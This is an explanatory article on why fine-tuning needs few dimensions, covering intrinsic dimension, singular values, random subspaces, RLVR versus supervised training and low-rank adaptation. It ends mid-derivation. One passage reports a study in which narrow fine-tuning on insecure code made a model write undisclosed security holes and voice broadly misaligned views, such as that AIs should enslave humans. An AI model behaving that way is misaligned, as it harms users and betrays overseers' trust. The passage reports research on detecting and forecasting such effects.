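# Low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning and what low-rank adaptation changes

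## Fine-tuning, weight updates and three meanings of a small update

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already learned from a large, general body of data. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Fine-tuning then adapts this model to a narrower job, such as classifying sentences, following instructions or solving mathematics problems.

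Researchers have known since about 2020 that fine-tuning can often succeed when training adjusts very few numbers. Adjusting only a few hundred can recover most of the performance gained by adjusting hundreds of millions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with less memory, limits the change to the model in a related but different way. If training can change the model in so few ways, people may be able to predict the result. Whether they can depends on what "few" and "predict" mean, and each word has several possible meanings here.

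### Weights as a point, fine-tuning as a move

A language model computes with a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, has 7,615,487,488 of them, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026). If each weight is a coordinate, the model is a point in a space of 7.6 billion dimensions, and training moves that point. The update from fine-tuning is the difference $\theta - \theta_0$, where $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights and $\theta$ is the weights after fine-tuning.

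This picture makes it easy to say what a restricted training run is. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, write the fine-tuned weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z)$$

where $z$ is a short list of $d$ adjustable numbers and $P$ is a fixed rule, usually a random one, that spreads those few numbers across the full space. Training changes only $z$. Setting $z$ to zero gives back the base model exactly.

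"Base model" usually means a model that has only been pretrained, but here it means whatever set of weights the update starts from. Many fine-tuning experiments start from a model that has already had some tuning, such as the Qwen model with "Instruct" in its name.

Most of the weights are in matrices. A layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ and passes the result on. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in a model with several billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries. The update to one such matrix is $\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_0$, and full fine-tuning lets every entry vary.

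### Training on given answers and training on checked answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is to say that it raises the probability the model gives to each token $y_t$ of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this is the same loss as in pretraining, on a narrower set of data. Every token counts. If the example solves an equation in a chatty tone with the result in bold, the loss rewards the tone and the bold type along with the algebra.

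Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires a way to check a model's answers, but no example answers. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a fixed program checks each one, for instance by extracting the final number and comparing it with the known solution. A correct answer gets a constant reward (10 points in *Tulu 3*) and a wrong one gets nothing. Training then makes the rewarded answers more probable. *Tulu 3* also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities drift away from those of the starting model, though according to Lambert many later recipes for reasoning models dropped it.

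Morris and colleagues hypothesize that RLVR can get by with much smaller updates than SFT because it delivers less information. They argue that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so $k$ sampled answers to a prompt carry at most $k$ bits about the task. The model generated those answers itself, and without the reward their text teaches it nothing about how to do better. An example answer in SFT may run to hundreds of tokens, and nothing marks which ones matter, so the model has to absorb useful and useless detail alike.

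Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, hid two-digit numbers in the answers of some training records and trained the same small set of weights either with SFT or with reinforcement learning. SFT stored 92% of the bits in those numbers, while reinforcement learning stored none. Capacity cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases. The model rarely or never wrote the hidden number by chance, so no reward ever identified it.

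Developers normally use both. The *Tulu 3* recipe runs SFT on about a million examples, then trains on preferences between answers, then applies RLVR. The Chinese lab DeepSeek alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The total update in a released model is therefore often the sum of updates from several different kinds of training stages, while most research on small updates studies one stage at a time.

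### Singular values and rank

To say how complicated a matrix is, and so how complicated a $\Delta W$ is, one needs the singular value decomposition (SVD). Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $M$ by the input $(1, 1)$ gives $(3, 3)$, which points in the same direction and is three times as long. Multiplying $M$ by $(1, -1)$ leaves it unchanged. These two inputs are at right angles, and every other input is a weighted sum of them, so the two results describe $M$ completely.

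The SVD finds a description of this kind for any matrix at all. It consists of input directions at right angles to one another, an output direction for each (also at right angles), and a strength for each pair, the singular value. In $M$ the singular values are 3 and 1. Each output here happens to point the same way as its input; most matrices turn the input as well as stretching it. The decomposition also splits the matrix into a sum with one piece per direction:

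$$M = 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An update has the general form $\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$, where $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is the matching output direction and $\sigma_i$ is the strength. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest.

Rank is the number of nonzero singular values. $M$ has rank 2. Removing its weaker piece leaves a rank-1 matrix with 1.5 in all four entries, whose output always lies on the line through the origin and $(1, 1)$. This is the closest rank-1 matrix to $M$ when distance is the sum of squared differences between entries. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have any rank up to 4,096. Rank ignores the size of the nonzero singular values, so a direction with strength 0.0001 adds as much to it as a direction with strength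 3.

Researchers apply the SVD to fine-tuning in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some decompose $\Delta W$, which shows what training added. Others decompose the base and fine-tuned matrices separately and compare them, which shows how training changed the singular directions the model already had. The two methods can give different results, because even a rank-1 $\Delta W$ can shift many singular directions of the base matrix. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses the second method and finds that RLVR leaves the singular values of the weights nearly unchanged and updates the weights away from the strongest singular directions, while SFT updates them along those directions and distorts the singular values.

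### Few parameters, low rank, few bits

People call an update small in at least three senses. It may have few free parameters, meaning that training had few numbers to adjust. It may have low rank, or it may take few bits to store. The three often go together, and researchers switch between them, but none implies the others.

A weight update can have only one free parameter and still have full rank. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix could be given the update $\Delta W = tR$, where $R$ is a fixed random matrix with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution, and training adjusts only the number $t$. $R$ has full rank with probability one, so the update has rank 4,096 for any nonzero $t$. It changes all 16.8 million entries and acts on every input direction. This is the one-parameter case of the random-subspace method that Aghajanyan and colleagues used to estimate intrinsic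 dimension, the smallest number of free parameters with which training still reaches a set level of performance.

If the update can instead be any matrix of rank 1, it is the product of a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers. These give 8,191 degrees of freedom, because doubling the column and halving the row leaves the update unchanged. This is LoRA with the rank set to 1, its lowest setting. The update has the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have, but thousands of times as many free parameters as $tR$.

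| Update to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Free parameters | Highest possible rank | Storage at 16 bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry free | 16,777,216 | 4,096 | 33.6 million bytes |
| Column times row | 8,192 | 1 | 16,384 bytes |
| One number times a fixed random matrix | 1 | 4,096 | 2 bytes, plus the seed that regenerates the random matrix |

The two kinds of update also form sets with different shapes. The updates $tR$ form a straight line, and using $d$ random matrices instead of one gives a flat $d$-dimensional subspace. Rank-1 matrices don't form a flat subspace, because the sum of two of them usually has rank 2, and sums of enough of them can produce any matrix. LoRA at rank 1 therefore confines each update to a thin, curved set that spans the whole space, whereas a random subspace excludes nearly all directions from the start.

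A third way to measure an update's size is in bits, which differs from counting parameters because a parameter does not hold a fixed amount of information. The 13 parameters in the title of Morris and colleagues' paper take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each and would take up 52 at 32 bits. How much information a trained parameter can hold also depends on where it is in the model. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new parameters added to a frozen base model, to memorise random sequences of tokens with no pattern to learn. The adapters held between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Of three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one in the best location held one and a half times as much as the one in the worst.

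How much an adapter can store is a separate question from how many bits a useful skill needs. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) measured how far a finished adapter can be compressed before it loses more than a tenth of what fine-tuning gained. The same datasets needed different file sizes on different base models, and the ranking of datasets by size could also change between models. A fine-tuning dataset therefore has no single size in bits that holds for every base model. The 26 bytes count only what a recipient still needs after receiving the base model's 7.6 billion weights and the rule for unpacking the file. Aghajanyan and colleagues had earlier interpreted intrinsic dimension as a description length. Their task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing took about 200 numbers and a random seed, which is less than a kilobyte. This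 interpretation connects the first sense of "small" to the third, but only once the precision of each stored number is fixed.

None of the three senses measures how far the weights move. In the update $tR$, $t$ can be 0.001 or 1,000, and a value of 1,000 would wreck the model.

### What there is to predict

People hope small updates will make training predictable, but testing the possible results in advance is practical only when the update has very few adjustable numbers. A run that can adjust one number can only end somewhere on one line, and an engineer could test models all along that line before training. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each take up only 26 bytes but have $2^{208}$ possible settings, about $4 \times 10^{62}$, which is too many to test one by one. Even for an update this small, prediction requires some theory or regularity that connects settings to results. Which regularity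 would help depends on which of three things one wants to predict.

One is the score on the trained task. The questions are how well the model will do after training, how many free parameters it needs to reach that score, and whether it will do as well on similar new problems as on the training problems.

Another is the path of the weights during training. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tracked the strongest singular direction of $\Delta W$ through reinforcement learning runs. It changed almost linearly, and they could predict its later state from early checkpoints with an average error below 5%. Supervised runs on the same models did not show this regularity. This kind of forecast can only be made after a run has begun, and predicting the weights does not by itself predict how the finished model will answer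 an unusual question.

The last target, and the one that matters most for safety, is behaviour that nobody trained for. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as praise for Nazi ideology or the claim that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. A score on the coding task would not have revealed this broader misalignment. The broad effect did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for the same insecure code, for example for teaching.

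Forecasting such side effects is still at an early stage. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of misbehaviour, and asked whether training would make the misbehaviour more common, as measured by multiple-choice questions. Leading language models, asked directly, did little better than chance. A purpose-built forecaster did clearly better. Given one case where the misbehaviour rose and one where it did not, it ranked the pair correctly about 80% of the time. It used a reading of the data, the record of earlier training runs and the model's behaviour before training, but not the update's number of free parameters, rank or size in bits.

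Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy on a task and still produce different models. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared models that the two methods had trained to equal accuracy. The models' weight matrices had visibly different singular directions, and the models had lost different amounts of their earlier language ability.

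## Measuring how few dimensions fine-tuning needs

Two training methods can reach the same accuracy with different weights because a task usually has a vast number of solutions. Intrinsic dimension measures this freedom. It is the smallest number of randomly chosen directions in weight space that training needs to succeed, and it roughly equals the number of constraints the task places on the weights. If it is small, the task must leave most of the weights free.

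*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure with a toy problem. The task is to choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to the last hundred, which add up to 10. Raising one number in a group and lowering another by the same amount breaks none of these ten equations, and there are 990 independent changes of this kind. The solutions therefore form a flat set of 990 dimensions inside a space of 1,000, and the intrinsic dimension is the difference, 10.

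A solver who had never seen the equations could still find this number by trying different values of $d$, each time starting from a random point and searching only along $d$ random directions. With ten directions, the search has ten unknowns and ten linear equations, so a solution exists with probability one. With nine, there are more equations than unknowns, and the search almost surely fails.

### Raising d until the score passes

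A neural network comes with no list of equations, so the experiment is the only option. It restricts the weights to $\theta = \theta_0 + P(z)$, with $d$ trainable numbers in $z$. The steps are:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way, with every weight free, and record its score.
2. Choose a small $d$, draw a random map $P$ and freeze it.
3. Start from $z = 0$ and train only $z$.
4. If the score is below 90% of the score from step 1, raise $d$ and repeat.

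The smallest $d$ that passes is $d_{90}$. If ordinary training reaches 85% accuracy, the threshold is 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%.

In the simplest version, $P$ is a matrix with a row for each of the model's $D$ weights and a column for each of the $d$ directions. Each training step computes the usual gradient $g$ over all $D$ weights, then multiplies it by $P^\top$ to get the slope of the loss along each allowed direction. Random-subspace training is useful for measuring how many dimensions fine-tuning needs, but it is slower than ordinary training because each step runs the full network and also applies $P$.

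The 90% threshold is a convention. Li and colleagues first looked for the dimension at which restricted training fully matches ordinary training, but the result varied widely. It could be almost as high as $D$ when the ordinary model was very well tuned, and much lower when the restriction happened to improve the score slightly. They chose 90% after looking at plots of score against $d$.

They started from random weights rather than a pretrained model. A network with 199,210 weights that reads handwritten digits had a $d_{90}$ of about 750. Across 20 such networks of different depths and widths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 and $d_{90}$ by a factor of 1.33. Shuffling the labels, so that the network could only memorise them, raised $d_{90}$ for the same architecture from about 750 to 190,000. So $d_{90}$ depends much more on what there is to learn than on the size of the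 network. It isn't always small, though. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in many categories, a network with 1.25 million weights reached 55.5% accuracy with ordinary training and 34.3% with 500,000 trainable numbers, equal to 40% of its weight count.

### The Fastfood transform and layer scaling

Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the procedure to fine-tuning, with the pretrained weights as $\theta_0$. The immediate obstacle was the size of $P$. RoBERTa-Large, one of the language models they studied, has about 355 million weights, so a $P$ with 1,000 columns has 355 billion entries and takes up 1.42 terabytes.

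The Fastfood transform, which Le, Sarlós and Smola published in 2013 for a different purpose, avoids storing the matrix. It replaces one big random matrix with a chain of simple operations:

$$M = H\,G\,\Pi\,H\,B$$

The chain acts from right to left. $B$ randomly flips the signs of the input numbers. $H$, a Hadamard matrix, mixes them, so that each output adds or subtracts every input in a fixed pattern. $\Pi$ shuffles the order, $G$ multiplies each number by a separate draw from a normal distribution, and $H$ mixes them again. For two numbers, $H$ turns $(a, b)$ into $(a+b,\ a-b)$, up to scale. Larger versions repeat this on pairs, so mixing 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds of additions and subtractions.

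One chain turns 1,024 numbers into 1,024 other numbers. Stacking about 347,000 chains, each with different random draws, produces a value for each of the 355 million weights. The output is close to what a dense random matrix would give, but memory grows with $D$ instead of $D \times d$, and time grows with $D \log d$. For a network of 60 million weights and a $d$ of 600,000, Li and colleagues timed one forward and backward pass through the map at 0.8 seconds and estimated that the dense matrix would take more than an hour.

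Aghajanyan and colleagues also tried a variant that takes account of the model's layers. For layer $i$ it sets

$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i\, P(z)_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a trainable multiplier. A model with $m$ layers spends $m$ of its $d$ numbers on multipliers and has $d - m$ left for $z$. Training can then put more of the change into the layers that matter for the task. The price is some geometric simplicity: because $\lambda_i$ multiplies $z$, the reachable updates no longer form a flat subspace.

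### What the 2020 experiments found

Both main tasks have yes-or-no answers. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP is the same task with pairs of questions and has about 363,000 examples. For each model and task, Aghajanyan and colleagues ran 100 restricted trainings with $d$ between 10 and 10,000, and tried four learning rates (step sizes) in each. The $d$ numbers also controlled the new output layer that turns the model's internal state into a yes or no, so $d$ counts everything that was trained.

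| Model | MRPC, layer-scaled | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-scaled | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large needs less than one trainable parameter per million weights to pass the threshold on MRPC. It needs less than four times as many on QQP, even though QQP has about a hundred times as many examples. Layer scaling more than halves the number of parameters needed for BERT-Large on MRPC but makes no difference for RoBERTa-Large on QQP.

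Even 207 numbers could in principle store every MRPC training label. At 32 bits each, they take up 6,624 bits, while the labels hold at most about 3,700, one for each yes or no. The model did learn something general, since the scores come from separate evaluation examples, but the count alone would not have shown that.

To see where the low dimension comes from, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured $d_{90}$ on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily as pretraining went on, although the model never saw the tasks during pretraining. A sentiment task built from Yelp reviews had a lower $d_{90}$ throughout than ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool language models. The threshold for each checkpoint was 90% of what full fine-tuning of that checkpoint achieved. Later checkpoints scored higher, so the threshold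 rose while $d_{90}$ fell. The researchers tuned the learning rate carefully only for $d$ below 10,000 and used a single fixed rate for everything larger, so the high values early in pretraining may be somewhat too high.

Checkpoints with a lower $d_{90}$ also had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The paper derives a generalisation bound that grows with $d$ instead of with the number of weights.

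Larger models also tended to have a lower $d_{90}$ on MRPC, across published models from eight families. Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to isolate the effect of size by training one recipe at many sizes. The models they compared also differ in training data and method, and these differences matter a lot. In the table, for example, the smaller RoBERTa has a lower $d_{90}$ than the larger BERT on both tasks. The evidence that more pretraining lowers the dimension is therefore stronger than the evidence that more weights do.

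### Why a random subspace can contain a solution

In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always hits a given plane, while two random lines almost always miss. In general, in a space of $D$ dimensions, a flat set of $s$ dimensions and a random flat set of $d$ dimensions almost always meet when $s + d \geq D$. So if a task fixes only 200 combinations of a model's weights and leaves the rest free, 200 random directions are enough to reach a solution, whether the model has a million weights or a billion.

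Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, made this counting into a definition. The intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions $\Theta$ is

$$d_{\text{int}}(\Theta) = \min\{\, d : \text{a random } d\text{-dimensional plane meets } \Theta \text{ with probability } 1 \,\}$$

For flat sets, they proved that this equals $D - s$ and that the probability of a meeting jumps from 0 to 1 at exactly that point.

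They also worked out a case with neural networks. A small "teacher" network with $R$ neurons generates the data, and a larger "student" with $M$ neurons has to reproduce it from unlimited examples. If every neuron takes $n$ inputs, the student has $M(n+2)$ weights, and its intrinsic dimension lies between $R(n-2)+M$ and $R(n+1)+M$ (the lower limit requires $n \geq 5$). With 100 inputs, 5 teacher neurons and 1,000 student neurons, the student has 102,000 weights and an intrinsic dimension between 1,490 and 1,505. Each additional student neuron adds 102 weights but raises both limits by only one. This fits the earlier finding that $d_{90}$ hardly changed as digit-recognition networks grew.

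Curved solution sets are harder for a random subspace to hit. A plane and the surface of a ball both have two dimensions, but in three-dimensional space a random line or plane can miss the ball, and only the whole space is certain to meet it. By the strict definition, the plane therefore has intrinsic dimension 1 and the sphere has 3. Araya and colleagues show that every bounded solution set has the full intrinsic dimension $D$. Even a standard penalty on the size of the weights, which makes the student's solution set bounded, raises the set's intrinsic dimension to the student's full number of weights.

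The measured dimension is low largely because researchers accept 90% of full fine-tuning's score, which enlarges the set of parameter values that count as a solution. The experiment also only has to succeed for the random maps that researchers actually draw, rather than for every possible map.

*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case with a tolerance and a fixed starting point, which is closer to fine-tuning. If the good solutions fill a ball of radius $\rho$ whose centre is a distance $r$ from the starting point, a random subspace through that point needs about a fraction $1 - \rho^2/r^2$ of all dimensions to hit the ball. That is 75% even when the radius is half the distance. A few hundred dimensions can be enough only if the good region extends a long way in nearly every direction and is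 narrow in just a few.

Near a good solution the loss is roughly a bowl, steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Let $\lambda_i$ be the steepness (curvature) in direction $i$, $R$ the distance from the start to the solution, and $\varepsilon$ the extra loss one is willing to accept. A cautious estimate of the dimension needed, which Cheng and colleagues trace to earlier work by Larsen and colleagues, is

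$$d \approx \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i R^2}{\lambda_i R^2 + 2\varepsilon}$$

A direction counts as nearly 1 if moving a distance $R$ along it would raise the loss by far more than the tolerance, and as nearly 0 if it would raise the loss by far less. For example, 50 steep directions that count 0.99 each and a million flat ones that count 0.0001 each add up to about 150. Studies of trained networks tend to find a few steep directions and a great many flat ones.

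Pretraining may lower $d_{90}$ by leaving the model closer to solutions for ordinary language tasks, which would shrink $R$ and therefore every term in the formula. This is a plausible explanation of the trend in the 2020 experiments, but they did not measure these distances.

The estimate ignores the direction in which the solution lies. If the solution lies mostly along steep directions, the search has to get those directions right, which requires more dimensions. In artificial examples with everything else held equal, Cheng and colleagues found that direction alone changed the required dimension by up to 37 times. Their refined formula, which includes the direction, came within 1% of the measured value in six tests on bowl-shaped approximations taken from small trained networks. But the formula can't be computed from the base model alone, because it requires an estimate of where the solution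 is, for instance from a short pilot run.

### Pretrained and untrained networks compared

In real training, as in idealised bowls, the share of runs that succeed jumps from almost none to almost all over a narrow range of $d$. Cheng and colleagues report the value of $d$ at which half of the runs reach a preset training loss. They fine-tuned bert-tiny, a pretrained model with 4.4 million weights, to classify the sentiment of sentences. They froze its input embeddings, which hold most of the weights, and adapted the other 413,314. Half of the runs succeeded at $d = 1{,}792$ with one kind of random map and $d = 2{,}560$ with another, or 0.43% and 0.62% of the adapted weights. Two small image networks trained from scratch needed between 14% and 32%.

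The comparison doesn't show that pretraining accounts for the whole difference, and Cheng and colleagues warn that it is not a controlled one. The models, data, training budgets and success criteria all differ. The absolute counts also overlap. The two image networks needed between 939 and 6,144 numbers, and their percentages are high mainly because they have only 6,634 and 19,466 weights. A larger image model with 1.8 million weights, also trained from scratch, needed between 0.02% and 0.18%, a lower percentage than bert-tiny. Its target was easy, since the ordinary model that set it reached only 36% accuracy on one dataset and 14% on the other. The RoBERTa checkpoints are better evidence for an effect of pretraining because the architecture and the tasks stay the same across them.

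### Good solutions close to pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for the effect of pretraining without training anything further. They added random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model and checked whether it had become better at a task. The share of noise draws that help by at least a margin $m$ is what they call the solution density:

$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\, s(\theta + \epsilon) \geq s(\theta) + m \,\big]$$

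Here $s$ is the task score and $\sigma$, the size of the noise, was 0.005. In the Qwen2.5 family, the density rose steadily with size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, even when $m$ was large enough to exclude trivial gains. These models at least share a family, so this is a fairer comparison of sizes than the one from 2020.

Density measures the share of nearby weight settings that improve on the base model. Unlike the threshold for intrinsic dimension, this bar can be far below 90% of full fine-tuning performance. The two measures might still be connected. Suppose, for example, that a task improves whenever the noise has the right sign in each of $k$ particular directions. The chance of that is $2^{-k}$, however many weights the model has, so guessing works well when $k = 5$ (one in 32) but is hopeless when $k = 100$. Gan and Isola suggest a similar explanation, in which pretraining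 leaves a broad region of workable weights and each task depends on only a few directions within it.

They then turned guessing into a training method, RandOpt. It tries thousands of random changes to the model's weights, keeps the 50 that work best on the training problems, and combines the resulting models' answers to each new problem by vote. RandOpt matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most settings with the same training compute, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. It achieved almost nothing when it started from random weights, and it failed on GPT-2, a small early language model.

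Much of this success came from voting and from correcting the format of answers. A single model picked by RandOpt did substantially worse, and the rival methods also improved when they could vote over 50 answers. On grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from questions where the base model already had the right answer but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Only the 12.3 points are evidence that better mathematical reasoning lies close to the pretrained weights.

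The randomly changed models also specialized. Gan and Isola scored 500 of them on seven tasks covering mathematics, code, story writing and chemistry. Those that gained most on one task tended to lose on others, and this pattern grew stronger with model size. So two solutions that are equally good at the trained task can differ in their effects on other tasks, and knowing how many dimensions the task needs doesn't help predict which solution training will find.

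Variety in pretraining seems to matter too. In a toy version, Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves. Noise hardly changed the predictions of an untrained network. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, noise produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. A network pretrained only on straight lines already predicted the test line almost perfectly, so noise did not help.

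### The form of the training examples changes the dimension

The studies so far mostly keep the examples fixed and vary the model. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead kept the model fixed and varied the example solutions. They wrote the solutions to one set of grade-school mathematics problems in 14 ways, from the bare answer to long worked reasoning. Then they fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 model with 4 billion weights on each version and looked for the smallest number of trainable parameters that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems.

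They trained LoRA adapters of 30 different sizes instead of using random subspaces, which are hard to train in for models of this size. The smallest adapter has hundreds of thousands of parameters, so the order of the results matters, but their values are not comparable with the 207 for RoBERTa-Large. The accuracy column gives the geometric mean over six test sets.

| Form of the example solutions | Parameters needed (millions) | Test accuracy |
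|---|---|---|
| A program, which a computer then runs | 1.49 | 46.2% |
| Worked reasoning of any length | 2.05 | 42.0% |
| One or two sentences of reasoning | 3.92 | 32.6% |
| The same, with two irrelevant steps added | 533 | 26.3% |
| Very short, equation-style reasoning | 533 | 22.1% |
| The answer alone | 5,246 | 7.2% |

Good reasoning reduced the number of parameters needed, even though it gave the model more text to learn. A model trained to answer without intermediate steps has to fit something close to a list of unrelated facts, while intermediate steps break the problem into parts it can already do. Across all 14 formats, the rank correlation between low dimension and high test accuracy was 0.93, and it was 0.75 for the 1-billion-weight version of Gemma-3. Solution length was a much weaker predictor of accuracy (0.31 and 0.24).

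Part of this correlation follows from the set-up. Every format had to pass the same absolute threshold, so a format that the model learns badly at any size gets a high dimension. When a computer runs the program, the model also no longer has to do the arithmetic, which makes the task easier. Two other results are harder to attribute to the set-up. When Prasad and colleagues replaced half of the worked solutions with ones that led to a wrong answer, the number of parameters needed rose about 125-fold, from 2.05 million to 257 million. On a group of puzzles about rotating cubes, number sequences and counting rectangles, the bare answer had the lowest dimension of the four formats tested and also gave the best accuracy. Reasoning text helps when it makes the step from question to answer easier for that particular model, so adding more of it does not always lower the dimension.

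Intrinsic dimension is measured for a particular model, set of examples and threshold, so grade-school mathematics has no single intrinsic dimension.

### Limits of the measure

With hindsight, one direction is always enough, because someone who knew the straight line from the base weights to the fine-tuned weights could reach the solution by adjusting a single number. $d_{90}$ is informative because its directions are drawn at random, without regard to the task. It is an upper bound on the number of dimensions a better choice of directions would need, and Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true figure is probably much lower than theirs. Failed runs are weaker evidence than successful ones, because the subspace may contain a solution that the training algorithm failed to find.

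A low $d_{90}$ does not show that full fine-tuning moves through a small subspace. On average, a random $d$-dimensional subspace captures only a fraction $d/D$ of the squared length of an update. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, with 322 plain random directions and 355 million weights, that is less than a millionth. The restricted run's update must therefore lie almost at right angles to the update from full fine-tuning, even though both runs start from the same point and reach similar scores. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that nobody had yet shown ordinary training to work within such a low-dimensional space.

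The measured dimension also depends on the training setup. On a small image network, Cheng and colleagues found that one random map needed twice as many dimensions as another, but on a second network the other map needed more. A different training algorithm raised the count by up to a factor of two, and allowing twenty times as much extra loss lowered it by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. If the learning rate stays the same while $d$ grows, the success rate can appear to fall even though the search has more freedom. These effects are too small to change the contrast between hundreds of dimensions and hundreds of millions of parameters, but they make small differences between published values of $d_{90}$ hard to interpret.

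The 90% threshold can also overstate how much a model has learned. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing already scores 50%. A model that scores 76.5% where full fine-tuning scores 85% has gained 26.5 of the 35 points above guessing, or about three-quarters of the possible improvement. Gaining the rest can require many more dimensions. Li and colleagues trained a 280,000-weight image network that needed between 1,000 and 2,000 dimensions to pass the threshold set by a weaker network, and between 20,000 and 50,000 to pass 90% of its own best score. Cheng and colleagues saw a wider gap in a network with 11 million weights. Training about 6,000 numbers was enough to reach a lenient target for training loss, but they used 1,048,576, or 9.4% of the number of weights, to match the test accuracy of a properly tuned full model.

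The well-known low figures come from short classification tasks. A model that answers yes or no about a pair of sentences needs to move only one boundary in a representation that pretraining has already built, and a few hundred adjustments may well be enough. Writing a correct program or a page of reasoning involves hundreds of successive choices, each of which can go wrong. The 2020 experiments did not test tasks like these, and later claims about them, including TinyLoRA's result with 13 trained parameters, rely on other ways of restricting the update.

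## How low-rank adaptation restricts the update

When developers restrict fine-tuning in practice, they usually use low-rank adaptation rather than a random subspace. Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed it in *LoRA* (2021) as a way to adapt GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, using less compute and memory than full fine-tuning. It limits the rank of the update to each weight matrix, which indirectly limits the number of free parameters.

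### Two thin matrices

LoRA leaves the base matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds a trainable product to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The developer chooses the rank $r$ and the constant $\alpha$ before training, and training changes only $A$ and $B$.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 entries each, so low-rank adaptation trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 0.78% as many. As at rank 1, a few of these numbers are redundant, because inserting any invertible 16 by 16 matrix and its inverse between $B$ and $A$ leaves the product unchanged. This removes 256 degrees of freedom.

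For an input $x$, $A$ turns its 4,096 numbers into 16, and $B$ turns those 16 into a correction of 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to $W_0x$. If $A$ maps two inputs to the same 16 numbers, both get the same correction. The inputs that $A$ maps to zero form a space of 4,080 dimensions, and they get no correction.

The rank limit excludes some very simple changes. Suppose the ideal update adds 1% of the input to the output. Then $\Delta W$ is 0.01 times the identity matrix, which has 4,096 equal singular values, so the best rank-16 approximation captures only 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of its squared Frobenius norm. The limit applies only to the update, so the adapted matrix $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ normally has full rank, because $W_0$ does.

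### Why one matrix starts at zero

Training starts with small random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product is then zero, so the first forward pass is exactly that of the base model. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix $W$, which is what full fine-tuning would use. The chain rule gives

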